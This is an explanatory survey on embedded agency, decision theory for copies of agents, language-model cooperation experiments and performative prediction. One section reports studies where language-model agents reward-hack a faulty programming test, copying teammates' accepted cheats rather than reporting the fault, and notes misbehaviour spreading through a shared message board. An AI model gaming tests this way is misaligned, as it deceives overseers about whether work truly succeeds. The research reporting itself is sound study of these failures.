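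The matching pennies result also depends on exact ties. Dean Foster and Peyton Young proved in 2001 that after small random changes to the payoffs, rational players will almost certainly fail to learn to predict each other. Players randomise only when two actions have exactly the same value, and a random change almost always breaks the tie. Wyeth and colleagues avoid this result because their class contains only countably many games and the oracle can adjust the agents' beliefs until the values match exactly, a precision that real agents can't count on.

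Reflective AIXI also has unlimited computing power, so it never has to decide what is worth thinking about and has no use for a calculator or a faster chip. Wyeth and Hutter consider this its main limitation, because it leaves unclear how such an agent would treat improvements to itself. *The World Is Bigger!* instead models an agent whose capacity can't exceed the size of its finite internal state.

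The oracle leaves the channels between agent and world in place. In Wyeth and colleagues' games, the world a player faces doesn't depend on the player's strategy, and nothing in that world can rewrite the strategy. The world can contain other agents of the same kind, but damage to the agent's own hardware has to be modelled separately.

### Learning rules that cover part of the world

Kusum (2026) shows how much reflective oracles help with the echo problem by studying Solomonoff induction, the prediction method AIXI uses, with hypotheses that can consult one. The question is whether the predictor can learn a rule that covers only some of the data, such as "every second bit copies the one before", when the other bits may come from any source.

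Kusum proves that it can, even when the rule is random. If every percept matches the preceding action with probability 0.9, the predictor's forecasts for those percepts converge to 0.9 whatever the actions are. This answers the question about random environments that joint AIXI left open, but only for the reflective version. It is still open for the ordinary predictor.

The proof builds a rival hypothesis that uses the rule wherever it applies and the predictor's own forecasts everywhere else. With a reflective oracle, this rival belongs to the hypothesis class, though in the ordinary theory it may be too hard to compute to be included. The predictor can't do much worse than any hypothesis in its class, and it matches the rival exactly on the bits that the rule doesn't cover. So it must do nearly as well as the rival on the bits that the rule does cover.

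If K is the length in bits of the shortest description of the rule and C is a constant, the expected number of forecasts that are off by more than ε is at most

$$\frac{(K+C)\ln 2}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

If K and C add up to 100 bits, the predictor's probability will be off by more than 0.1 at most about 3,500 times in expectation, however long it runs.

The rule can also give a range, such as "the chance of heads is between 0.4 and 0.6", and the forecasts then converge to that range. Unlike the observer in the coin example, Kusum's predictor is calibrated on every sequence, even one that no hypothesis in its class explains. If it keeps giving probabilities between 0.6 and 0.7, then in the long run between 60 and 70 per cent of those events happen, with less weight on forecasts near the ends of the range.

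These guarantees apply to percepts that follow the actions the agent takes, so they don't ensure good forecasts for actions it avoids. This is the main difficulty for agents that are unsure of their own future behaviour.

### Doubting one's own future choices

AIXI assumes that it will always choose well in future. Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, replace this assumption with a prediction. Their agent, Self-AIXI, keeps a weighted average ξ of possible environments and another, ζ, of policies that it might be following. It updates ξ on its percepts and ζ on its own actions. The two agents choose as follows:

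$$\begin{aligned}
\text{AIXI:}\quad & a=\arg\max_a Q^{*}_{\xi}(h,a)\\
\text{Self-AIXI:}\quad & a=\arg\max_a Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h,a)
\end{aligned}$$

Q* is the value of taking action a and then acting optimally, while Q^ζ is the value of taking a and then behaving as the self-model predicts. Self-AIXI optimises only the present step, but its choice becomes data for the self-model. The self-model then learns to predict slightly better behaviour, which the next choice can improve on.

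Self-AIXI therefore values actions much as Sarsa did in the whisky-and-gold gridworld, while AIXI is closer to Q-learning. Catt and colleagues had a more practical motivation. Programs such as MuZero, which plays Go and chess, save effort on later searches by training a model to imitate the moves that their search finds. In small experiments, an approximation of Self-AIXI beat a planning-based approximation of AIXI in three environments and tied in two.

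Catt and colleagues prove, under two assumptions, that the expected gap between Self-AIXI's performance and the best possible, judged by its own beliefs about the environment, shrinks to zero.

- Self-AIXI's own policy is among the policies it considers. Catt and colleagues give no interesting class for which this is true. Wyeth and colleagues supply one by using a reflective oracle.
- The agent is "sensible off-policy". Roughly, its expected losses after the worst action it could take now are not much greater than those after the action it does take. With a discount factor of 0.9, they may be at most about 11 per cent greater.

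The second assumption is the weak point. Catt and colleagues expect it to hold except in exotic cases, but Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, replies that it "essentially assumes the conclusion" and gives an example called sink or swim. An agent on one island wants to reach another and is an excellent swimmer, but once in the water it could also choose to sink.

Suppose reaching the other island is worth 10, staying is worth 0 and drowning is worth −100. AIXI assumes it will choose to swim, so it jumps. If Self-AIXI is only 80 per cent sure that it would swim, jumping is worth 8 − 20 = −12, so it stays. It would jump only if it were more than about 91 per cent sure, and because it never jumps, it never finds out that it would have swum.

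In whisky and gold, an agent drinks the whisky because it assumes it will choose well afterwards. Sink or swim shows the opposite mistake, in which an agent may refuse a safe swim because it doubts its later choices. The agent could avoid this second mistake by planning its whole route in advance, but then it couldn't allow for the possibility that something will interfere with those choices.

### Predicting oneself with a reflective oracle

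Wyeth combines the three ideas in self-reflective AIXI, which predicts actions and percepts together like joint AIXI, uses a reflective oracle, and plans one step at a time like Self-AIXI. Meulemans and colleagues apply similar ideas to groups of agents that predict one another.

One of Wyeth's examples is a robot that cleans up a nuclear site, where radiation in some rooms can flip bits in its memory and make it misbehave. AIXI would keep going back into those rooms, each time planning to behave properly. Self-reflective AIXI can learn that entering a room tends to lead to bad actions, without having to recompute its intended actions as Wyeth's repair for the anvil problem does. Wyeth argues that its choices become nearly optimal in the long run if the interference always leaves every action some fixed chance of happening. The agent then tries actions it might otherwise be too cautious to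 explore, though this helps little if one of them is fatal.

Wyeth shows that, with a reflective oracle, starting with one joint belief about the agent and the world gives every history the same probability, up to a constant factor, as starting with separate beliefs about each. The choice therefore hardly matters. An agent that starts with separate beliefs can learn that its actions and its surroundings are connected, and one that starts with a joint belief can learn that they aren't.

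Self-reflective AIXI never divides zero by zero, because it gives every finite history a nonzero probability. But Wyeth leaves open what happens if it reads its own code and the probability of some action falls close to zero. The five-and-ten problem suggests its estimates for such an action could be badly wrong.

Wyeth also tried to prove that the agent is nearly optimal in deterministic environments if it trusts itself enough. The proof failed because the agent can underestimate the value of actions it doesn't take. Wyeth has marked the theorem as broken and doubts that it is true as stated.

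### Letting the world run the agent

All these agents do their thinking outside the world, like Ring and Orseau's mortal agents, whose code ran on a separate computer. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, remove that computer. The agent becomes a pattern of bits in the environment, and the environment computes what the pattern turns into next. The value of a history of patterns is

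$$V(\pi_{1:t-1})=\sum_{\pi_t}\rho(\pi_t\mid\pi_{1:t-1})\,\bigl[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t})+V(\pi_{1:t})\bigr]$$

Here π_t is the agent at step t, including its memory, and ρ is the probability that the environment produces that version of the agent from the earlier ones. The utility function u scores the history so far, and γ_t weights step t. Actions and observations no longer appear, because the environment can read and write the agent's bits directly.

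The best agent is the initial program with the highest value, among programs of at most l bits:

$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi_1\,:\,\ell(\pi_1)\le l}V(\pi_1)$$

Without the limit on length, the best program might be infinitely long. After the first step, the environment determines how large the agent is and how much it can compute.

Orseau and Ring illustrate this with a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to simple rules. The agent starts as a square of cells containing a pattern called its heart, and utility is 1 for each step that the heart survives. Moving patterns from outside can destroy the heart. Suppose one initial program keeps the heart intact with probability 0.9 per step and another with probability 0.99. Without discounting, the heart survives for an average of 9 more steps under the first program and 99 under the second, so the second is better.

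The formula would also assign the correct value to the delivery robot's battery. Once a robot has sold its battery, ρ assigns almost all probability to later versions that do nothing, so a program that keeps the battery scores higher.

The only arg max left in the formula is over the initial program. Orseau and Ring say that only the programmers who write it make a genuine choice, since the environment computes everything afterwards. The programmers are part of the environment too, but the formula treats their choice as a free input, so the theory still places one optimiser outside the world when the agent is designed.

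Orseau and Ring offer definitions and new questions rather than guarantees about learning. One of their few general results is that when the environment can read an agent's code, no agent can do as well as all others in every environment, even in the long run. This is because, for any agent, some environment always gives it a reward of 0 and gives every other agent 1.

Self-improvement brings a further problem. Suppose an agent wants someone to press a button eventually, and it doesn't matter when. It proves that its next version will make sure this happens, so it does something else today. Each later version reasons the same way, and nobody ever presses the button. In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, a working paper that MIRI (2014) announced, Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares show that naive ways for a logical agent to reason about its successors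 can lead to this "procrastination paradox".

The most common objection is that the theory assumes too little to guide design. Wyeth and Hutter accept that it seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but doubt that it is a useful theory of intelligence. To compare two programs for a robot, a designer would have to know ρ, which covers everything from the physics of the robot's chip to the people who might switch it off. Orseau and Ring admit that "we greatly lack insight into ρ". *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* adds that the theory offers no method for working out ρ, because it assumes nothing about how the agent observes its environment. AIXI includes a method for learning about its world, whereas in Orseau and Ring's theory any learning has to be part of the initial program, and the formula doesn't show how to write that program.

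## What does the isolated model get wrong when other agents are present?

An agent that shares its world with other agents can make mistakes that a lone agent can't. It may treat agents that learn as if their behaviour were fixed, or treat its own choice as independent of the choices of agents that think as it does. The people who test it may also wrongly assume that it will behave in a team as it does alone. These mistakes have different remedies, and the mistake about independence is the strongest reason for including an agent in its own model.

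### Treating learners as fixed scenery

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other has chosen. One player's points are:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

An agent plays ten rounds against a player who has always cooperated but will answer any defection by defecting for the rest of the game. If the agent treats this cooperation as a fixed feature of the world, it expects 5 points per round from defecting and 3 from cooperating, so it defects. It expects 50 points in total but gets 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, for a total of 14. Steady cooperation would have earned it 30. The agent's optimisation harms it because its model omits the effect of its actions on the other player.

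This mistake comes from an extra assumption, common in reinforcement learning, that the environment follows the same rules throughout training. The isolated model doesn't require that assumption, since the environment in Hutter's formulation can include a player who learns or bears grudges. Meulemans and colleagues call learning of this kind retrospective. The agent improves its policy on past data, although the other agents have since changed their policies too. They propose that the agent should instead predict how the others will change and plan for that. Several earlier algorithms were designed to do this, but often on the assumption that the other agents weren't doing the same.

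A follow-up experiment suggests a simpler remedy. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents on 100-round games of the prisoner's dilemma. Each agent played half its games against another learner and half against simple fixed players chosen at random. Each fixed player had five set probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible results of the previous round. The agents had to work out from the play which kind of opponent they faced.

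Agents trained on this mixture learned to cooperate. Agents that met only other learners ended up defecting against each other, and so did agents that received their opponent's identity at the start. Weis and colleagues explain the difference in three steps, which they also tested separately:

1. Varied opponents teach an agent to recognise whom it is playing and adapt during the game.
2. An agent that adapts is open to extortion, meaning that its opponent can steer it into cooperating more than is fair.
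3. When two agents try to extort each other, each pushes the other towards cooperation, and training reinforces the result.

One of the two training methods was a standard algorithm in which each agent treats the others as part of its environment. Varied training partners were therefore enough to produce cooperation, without a new theory of agency. The experiment used small networks and a single game, so it doesn't show that varied partners would be enough in other settings.

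### The twin prisoner's dilemma

Now suppose the other player runs exactly the same program and the game lasts only one round, so the other player has no later chance to learn or retaliate.

Causal decision theory, which rates an action by what it causes, recommends defecting. If q is the probability that the twin cooperates, cooperating is worth 3q and defecting is worth 5q + (1 − q) = 1 + 4q, so defecting is better by 1 + q, whatever q is.

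Evidential decision theory, which also counts the agent's choice as evidence about the twin's, can recommend cooperating. If p is the probability that the other player makes the same choice as the agent, the two actions are worth

$$\text{cooperate: } 3p \qquad\qquad \text{defect: } p+5(1-p)=5-4p$$

Cooperating is better when 3p > 5 − 4p, or when p is above 5/7 (about 71 per cent). With an exact twin, p is 1, so cooperating is worth 3 and defecting is worth 1.

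Causal decision theorists reply that the agent's choice cannot change its twin's. An agent that cooperates gets good news about its twin, but given that news, it would have done better by defecting. Evidential theorists answer that it couldn't have done better. Two copies of a deterministic program with the same input can't do different things, so neither can collect the 5 points. A causal theorist can accept this and still say that it gives programmers a reason to build programs that cooperate but doesn't give a running program a reason to cooperate.

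The isolated model sides with causal decision theory, because it treats the agent's policy and its environment as independent.

The 5/7 threshold assumes that a player who doesn't match the agent does the opposite. If such a player instead defects whatever the agent does, cooperating is still worth 3p but defecting is always worth 1, so cooperating is better at any p above 1/3. How similar two agents must be for cooperating to be better therefore depends on what players who don't match would do.

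### Beliefs over whole universes

Meulemans and colleagues build evidential reasoning into a learning agent they call an embedded Bayesian agent. Each of its hypotheses is a "universe" that generates the agent's actions as well as its percepts. Like joint AIXI, the agent updates its beliefs on both, so its own move can change what it expects from other players. Reflective oracles, or a related device that Meulemans and colleagues introduce, allow several such agents to include one another in their hypothesis classes.

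An agent with these beliefs also predicts its own actions. The fully optimal version ignores these predictions when it plans, because it compares every possible policy. Versions that use less compute plan a few steps ahead and then assume they will act as predicted, much as Self-AIXI does.

What separates these agents from isolated ones is that they can believe in "functional similarity", which means that the agent's policy carries information about its environment. For a policy π and an environment ν, which includes the other players, the degree of similarity is

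$$S=\log_2\frac{w(\pi,\nu)}{w(\pi)\,w(\nu)}$$

Here w(π, ν) is the initial weight of the universe that combines policy π with environment ν, w(π) is the total weight of all universes with that policy, and w(ν) is the total weight of all universes with that environment. The average of S over all universes is the mutual information between policy and environment, which is the number of bits that learning one would reveal about the other.

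For example, suppose that half of all programs cooperate and half defect. An agent thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the other player is its copy, and otherwise expects a program picked at random. Its initial weights are:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| Agent defects | 0.125 | 0.375 |

If the two programs were independent, every entry would be 0.25. S is therefore about 0.58 bits when the players match and −1 bit when they don't, averaging 0.19 bits. If the agent cooperates, the chance that the other player does too is 0.375/0.5 = 75 per cent, just above the 5/7 threshold. Cooperating is worth 2.25 and defecting 2, so the agent cooperates even though it assigns only a 50 per cent probability to facing a copy. Meulemans and colleagues prove that when every S is zero, their agent behaves exactly like an isolated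 one.

They justify believing in similarity by appealing to simplicity. A world with two copies of one program takes roughly half as many bits to describe as a world with two different programs of the same size, so a prior that favours short descriptions favours worlds with copies. They prove that the average similarity under such a prior is always positive.

They also show that taking similarity into account never makes predictions worse on average, when each universe is weighted by the agent's own prior. Doing so can still make predictions worse for an agent that expects copies but keeps meeting strangers.

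### How two copies find each other out

Identical agents don't have to know in advance that they are identical in order to cooperate. In one example from Meulemans and colleagues, two copies play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly but care only about the present round. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 instead of the usual 5, 3, 1 and 0, an agent cooperates once it is more than 50% sure that the other player is a copy.

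Suppose each agent starts with a 10 per cent belief that the other is its copy, and thinks that a random program has an even chance of defecting in each round. Both agents defect at first, and every matching move is evidence that they are copies.

| Rounds in which both have defected | Belief that the other player is a copy | Next move |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | Defect |
| 1 | 18% | Defect |
| 2 | 31% | Defect |
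| 3 | 47% | Defect |
| 4 | 64% | Cooperate |

Once both agents switch, they cooperate for ever, but whether they switch depends on the prior. Some programs always defect, and no number of matching defections can rule them out. If such programs make up 20 per cent of the prior, the agents start cooperating only if they initially assign a probability above 1/6 to the other agent being a copy. With a lower probability, two identical agents keep defecting for ever.

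### Embedded equilibria

Game theorists usually call an outcome stable if it is a Nash equilibrium, in which no player would gain by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. Mutual cooperation in a single prisoner's dilemma fails this test. But a twin's strategy doesn't stay the same when the agent's changes, so Meulemans and colleagues define two alternatives:

- In a **subjective embedded equilibrium**, each agent does what is best according to its own beliefs about the universe, and those beliefs correctly predict the course of play.
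- In an **embedded equilibrium**, the agents also share a rule for what any action they never take would imply about the others, and each agent does what is best under that rule.

Mutual cooperation is an embedded equilibrium if the shared rule is that twins always match. The definition gives the ordinary Nash equilibrium when the rule is instead that the other players never change.

The main convergence theorem covers repeated games in which each agent sees every move and knows its own payoffs. With probability arbitrarily close to 1, the agents eventually come arbitrarily close to a subjective embedded equilibrium. If they all start with the same beliefs, their play also approaches that of an embedded equilibrium.

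The theorem depends mainly on the grain of truth condition, which is harder to meet here than for an isolated agent. The true universe now contains the agent's policy, and the policy depends on the agent's prior, so changing the prior also changes the universe it has to cover. The theorem also requires the agent to give every possible history some probability, which prevents division by zero, and to plan perfectly over an unlimited future.

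Agents that plan only a few steps ahead, like Self-AIXI, need the further assumption that they are "sensible off-policy". Meulemans and colleagues show that this assumption fails for the kind of universal prior that AIXI uses. They avoid needing the assumption by letting the agent plan further ahead as time passes.

Agents can reach an equilibrium and still do badly. When agents see only part of what happens and have to learn their rewards, any set of deterministic policies can be a subjective embedded equilibrium, given suitable beliefs. For instance, an agent convinced that any change in its behaviour would be catastrophic will never change it, so it never finds out otherwise.

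In this wider setting, even an isolated agent can learn to cooperate with its twin by coming to believe that its environment copies its actions. Its predictions would be right, but its explanation would be wrong, since its move doesn't cause the twin's. However, the isolated model gives the agent little reason to take the copying hypothesis seriously, whereas an embedded agent can expect its twin to match it because the twin is a copy.

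### Do language models cooperate with their own kind?

Many AI systems run on copies of a few language models, so the twin prisoner's dilemma is no longer only a thought experiment. Without information about how similar the players are, different models cooperate at very different rates. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), 25 models played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with identical prompts, and their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 to 71.5 per cent. More reasoning may reduce cooperation. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025), GPT-4o cooperated 95 per cent of the time in the prisoner's dilemma, while OpenAI's reasoning model o1 cooperated less.

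Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, gave nine models a score from 0 to 100 per cent for how similar the other player was. Each model then played a single round, ten times for each score. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected essentially every time. With a score, the models fell into several groups:

- Six models always defected at 0 per cent and always cooperated at 100 per cent. They reached full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80 per cent.
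- GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Its written reasoning tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker that it couldn't influence.
- Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often, 70 per cent of the time, at a score of 80 per cent, but its cooperation fell back to zero at higher scores.
- GPT-4o chose more or less at random throughout.

In their written reasoning, the models often cited their own payoffs and rarely the welfare of both players. This suggests that they cooperated because they expected to gain from it, as evidential decision theory recommends, rather than out of generosity.

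However, the models judged evidence poorly. In one condition, the score supposedly came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, which have no bearing on how a player will choose. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B treated such scores as noise, and when the score was 100 per cent, one of these two still cooperated about a quarter of the time and the other about two-thirds. An agent that cooperates because of a meaningless score gets 0 whenever the other player defects, so assuming too much similarity can reduce its payoff as much as assuming none.

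### Sharing a resource with copies of oneself

In a larger group, agents can harm one another through a resource they all need. Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Cooperate or Collapse* with a simulation called GovSim. In one scenario, five copies of a language model fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons. Each month they choose their catches privately, then see what everyone took and discuss it. The remaining fish double, up to 100 tons, but if less than 5 tons remain, the fish population collapses.

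If each agent takes 10 tons a month, the remaining 50 tons grow back to 100, and each agent catches 120 tons over a year. If each takes 20 tons in the first month, the lake is empty and each agent's total catch for the year is 20 tons.

Most of the 15 models behaved more like the second group. Across the lake and two equivalent scenarios, GPT-4o did best, sustaining the resource for all 12 months in 53 per cent of runs. Claude 3 Opus did so in 47 per cent, and many models never succeeded. Conversation reduced overuse by 21 per cent. Adding a newcomer instructed to maximise its own profit cut GPT-4o's success rate to 33 per cent.

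The agents also did much better with a prompt asking them to consider what would happen if everyone acted alike. According to *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), the prompt warns that if everyone takes more than a stated amount, there will be less next month. Piatti and colleagues took the idea from a theory of moral reasoning. But five copies of one model probably will act alike, so assuming that they will is also a sensible prediction.

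These losses don't prove that any single agent made a mistake. If four agents each take 20 tons, the fifth can't save the lake by taking nothing, because the 20 tons it leaves would double to 40 for the others to catch. To show that the agents harmed themselves unnecessarily, we need to know what a well-informed selfish agent would have done.

*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) reports this calculation for a newer experiment. Four copies of one model (GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite or Grok-4.3) each ran a household that had to keep its own electricity supply going and could draw on a shared energy reserve. The agents could not communicate or see what the others had taken. The experimenters varied how quickly the reserve refilled.

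All three models preserved the reserve when it could refill as fast as the households needed energy. When demand was 20 per cent above the maximum refill rate, every model overdrew the reserve. Within five to seven rounds, the average reserve fell below the level at which it refilled fastest, and the households later received worse service.

The calculation showed that this was avoidable. A central planner who valued each round at 95 per cent of the one before would have sustained the reserve, and so would equally patient households that each maximised only their own service. The actual results resembled those of much less patient households. Selfishness alone is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the results don't distinguish impatience from a failure to anticipate the other three agents, because either could produce the same overuse.

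Letting agents make their own rules helps in some conditions. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), which uses a version of GovSim, five agents fishing the same lake could penalise large catches, transfer resources or expel a member. When fish were abundant, self-government raised the share of runs in which all five survived by 22.5 percentage points. When the lake could not feed all five, this advantage disappeared, although longer reasoning and saved resources each helped somewhat. But reasoning does not reliably help. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which reasoning models contributed less to a common fund and avoided paying to punish others who contributed less.

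### Judging an agent by how it behaves alone

An evaluator who tested any of these households on a single energy request might see nothing wrong with its answer. The harm appears only when several agents act over many rounds. Being in a team can also change how each agent behaves, even if the underlying model stays the same.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, measured this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it played. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution failed. The instructions prohibited tricks such as writing code to recognise a particular test input. An agent could submit correct code and fail the test, stop and report the fault, or cheat to make the faulty test pass.

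In most of the experiments, the agents were copies of gpt-5.6-luna. In teams, each agent could open a record of its teammates' submissions. An automatic system usually marked work accepted if it passed the visible tests and rejected if it didn't. The agents' behaviour depended heavily on this record.

| What the agent could see | Share of agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only the task, with no teammates | 7% |
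| Teammates' honest work | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A teammate's cheat, after review by another AI | 34% |

The AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw its decisions went on to cheat.

Agents may have copied the accepted cheat because they took its acceptance as permission, or because it showed them how to pass an impossible test. Changing only the cheat's label changed how many agents copied it, which supports the permission explanation. But many agents also copied rejected cheats, so the demonstration probably matters too.

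Some of the effect doesn't require a team. One sentence, stating that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, led 30 of 68 agents to cheat while working alone. Only 4 of 68 team agents cheated when their record was empty and the sentence was missing. An evaluator could find part of the problem by testing a lone agent with more realistic instructions.

To test how far cheating could spread from one agent, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater and 64 honest agents in each. Each agent saw the latest work of six neighbours, without labels. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11 per cent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 per cent three rounds later. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. When the honest agents posted warnings about the faulty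 test, the final share of cheaters was 12 per cent. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends strongly on the task.

Warnings work best before a cheat is accepted. In smaller teams, 20 per cent of agents cheated after a warning about an unlabelled cheat, compared with 82 per cent after the same warning about an accepted one.

The habit could also carry over to a new task. Within a single conversation, 70 per cent of agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32 per cent of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap narrowed, with rates of 39 and 32 per cent.

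Not every model followed its teammates. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid notes that another 2026 study, by Hu and colleagues, found Claude Opus 4.7 much more likely than GPT-5.5 to copy a teammate's cheat. So a model that does well in one team may not do well in another.

The isolated model can describe all of this, since a fixed policy may respond differently to different histories. The evaluator errs by testing the policy only on histories that contain nobody else's work. It is less certain how much this matters outside the laboratory. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes bad behaviour that seems to have spread among a swarm of agents through a shared message board. But agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so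 the swarm may have encouraged misbehaviour that had begun without it.

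## What happens when the world reacts to the optimiser's own predictions?

People act on predictions, so a prediction can change the outcome it is about. An optimiser that ignores this may keep updating on fresh data and settle on a choice that looks best on those data, even though another choice would work better. It can even settle on the worst choice available. Modelling the world's reaction helps, but reactions are hard to measure and may change once people notice a new policy.

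### Predictions that change their own data

Suppose a bank uses a model to predict which borrowers will default and charges the risky ones more interest. The extra interest makes them more likely to default. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) calls such predictions "performative". The word comes from the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance such as "I promise" does something instead of describing something (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026, *Dissecting Performative Prediction*).

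*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) contrasts two kinds of hospital model. One predicts which patients will die. If doctors withdraw life-saving treatment from patients with a poor forecast, more of those patients die, and the model looks accurate. The other predicts which patients will soon be back in hospital. If staff give those patients extra care and they stay well, the model looks wrong even though it helped keep them out of hospital. Measured accuracy can therefore be high for a harmful model and low for a useful one.

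The isolated-optimiser model often leaves the agent's forecasts out of the list of actions. Adding them solves the problem in principle. Perdomo and colleagues note that any case of performative prediction can be recast as reinforcement learning, with the choice of predictive model as the action. The agent then has to learn how the world would react to predictive models it has never used, but it doesn't have to represent its own hardware or predict its own choices.

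### Stable and optimal models

Let θ stand for a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions. The distribution map D takes each θ to D(θ), the distribution of data that would result from using that model. If ℓ(z; θ) is the model's loss on a data point z, its performative risk is its average loss on the data that it produces itself:

$$PR(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

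Perdomo and colleagues define two things a designer might look for:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{optimal:}\quad & \theta_{PO}=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta)\\
\text{stable:}\quad & \theta_{PS}=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta_{PS})}\,\ell(z;\theta)
\end{aligned}$$

The designer finds the optimal model by comparing how well each model performs on the data that it would produce. A model is stable if it beats every alternative when all of them are tested on the data from that one model, so retraining it on those data returns the same model.

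Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin, and their formula also fits a simple bank with two groups of borrowers. If the bank forecast a 50 per cent default rate for everyone, 70 per cent of the riskier group and 30 per cent of the safer group would default. Every 10 points the bank adds to the riskier group's forecast raises that group's default rate by 2 points, and every 10 points it takes off the safer group's forecast lowers that group's rate by 2 points.

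A model fitted to the original data predicts that 70 per cent of the riskier group will default, but 74 per cent then do. The bank retrains the model, which now predicts 74 per cent, and 74.8 per cent default. With further retraining, the forecasts settle at 75 per cent, where forecast and outcome agree.

| Model | Forecast for the riskier group | Actual default rate | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
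| Fitted to the original data | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Stable | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.183 |

The optimal model's forecasts are slightly too extreme, but they push both groups' default rates further from 50 per cent, which makes individual defaults easier to predict. The model is optimal only by the bank's chosen measure, squared error, and it causes more defaults among people who were already struggling. A bank that cared about its borrowers or its profits would need a different measure.

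Stable models are easier to recognise than optimal ones. As Kehrenberg and colleagues point out, the bank can check whether its model is stable by retraining it on the data the model already produces. To check whether it is optimal, the bank would need to know how every other model would have done on the data that model would have produced.

### When retraining settles down

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

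$$\frac{\varepsilon\beta}{\gamma}<1$$

- ε limits how far the data can shift when the model changes by one unit. They measure the shift by the "earth mover's distance", the least work needed to reshape one distribution into the other, as if each were a pile of earth.
- β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change as the model or the data change.
- γ is the least curvature of the loss. A high value means that the loss rises steeply on either side of the best model.

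Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If this ratio is 0.5, ten rounds reduce the distance to less than a thousandth of what it was. In the bank example, the gap shrank by a factor of 5 each time, from 5 points to 1 and then to 0.2.

If the ratio is 1 or more, or the loss lacks the required smoothness or curvature, retraining may never settle on a stable model. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) show in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that when the ratio is just above 1, finding a stable model is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game. That problem probably has no efficient algorithm, so a better search method is unlikely to help in general. The result holds even when the loss is quadratic and the data shift linearly with the model.

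Sometimes no single model is stable. Suppose a navigation app forecasts the chance that a short cut will be jammed. If the forecast is above 50 per cent, drivers stay away and the road is clear. Otherwise they all take it and it jams. An app that retrains only on the latest day's data will forecast 0 per cent, then 100, then 0 again, and will be completely wrong every day.

An app that instead uses the average of all past days might forecast 0, 100, 50, 67, 50 and 60 per cent, gradually approaching 50. The road still jams every second day, but the app's squared error falls from 1 towards 0.25, the lowest possible for any fixed forecast here.

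Farina and Perdomo (2026) prove a general version of this result in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*. It applies to "no-regret" algorithms, whose average loss eventually gets as low as that of the best single model in hindsight. If a designer runs such an algorithm and then picks at random among all the models it has produced, the mixture is approximately stable, however the world reacts. With standard gradient descent and a convex loss, the remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/√T over T rounds, so halving it takes four times as many rounds.

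The result also covers several companies whose models affect one another's data. Earlier guarantees relied on a condition that becomes harder to meet as more companies join. For example, if each company has a ratio of 0.5, the condition holds for three companies but fails for four.

### A shop that learns to sell nothing

Stability can come at a high price. Suppose a shop chooses a quantity of stock q between 0 and 1. Customers like a well-stocked shop, so demand, measured as the price they will pay per unit, is e times q. Holding stock costs q²/2, so profit is

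$$\text{profit}=\text{demand}\times q-\tfrac12 q^2$$

The shop treats demand as a fact about its customers that doesn't depend on its own stock. If demand is d, the best quantity is q = d, so the shop always sets its next quantity to the demand it has just observed, which is e times its present quantity. With e = 0.75 and a full shop at the start, this happens:

| Round | Stock | Profit the shop expected | Actual profit |
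|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | – | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.281 | 0.141 |
| 3 | 0.5625 | 0.158 | 0.079 |
| 4 | 0.422 | 0.089 | 0.044 |
| Eventually | 0 | 0 | 0 |

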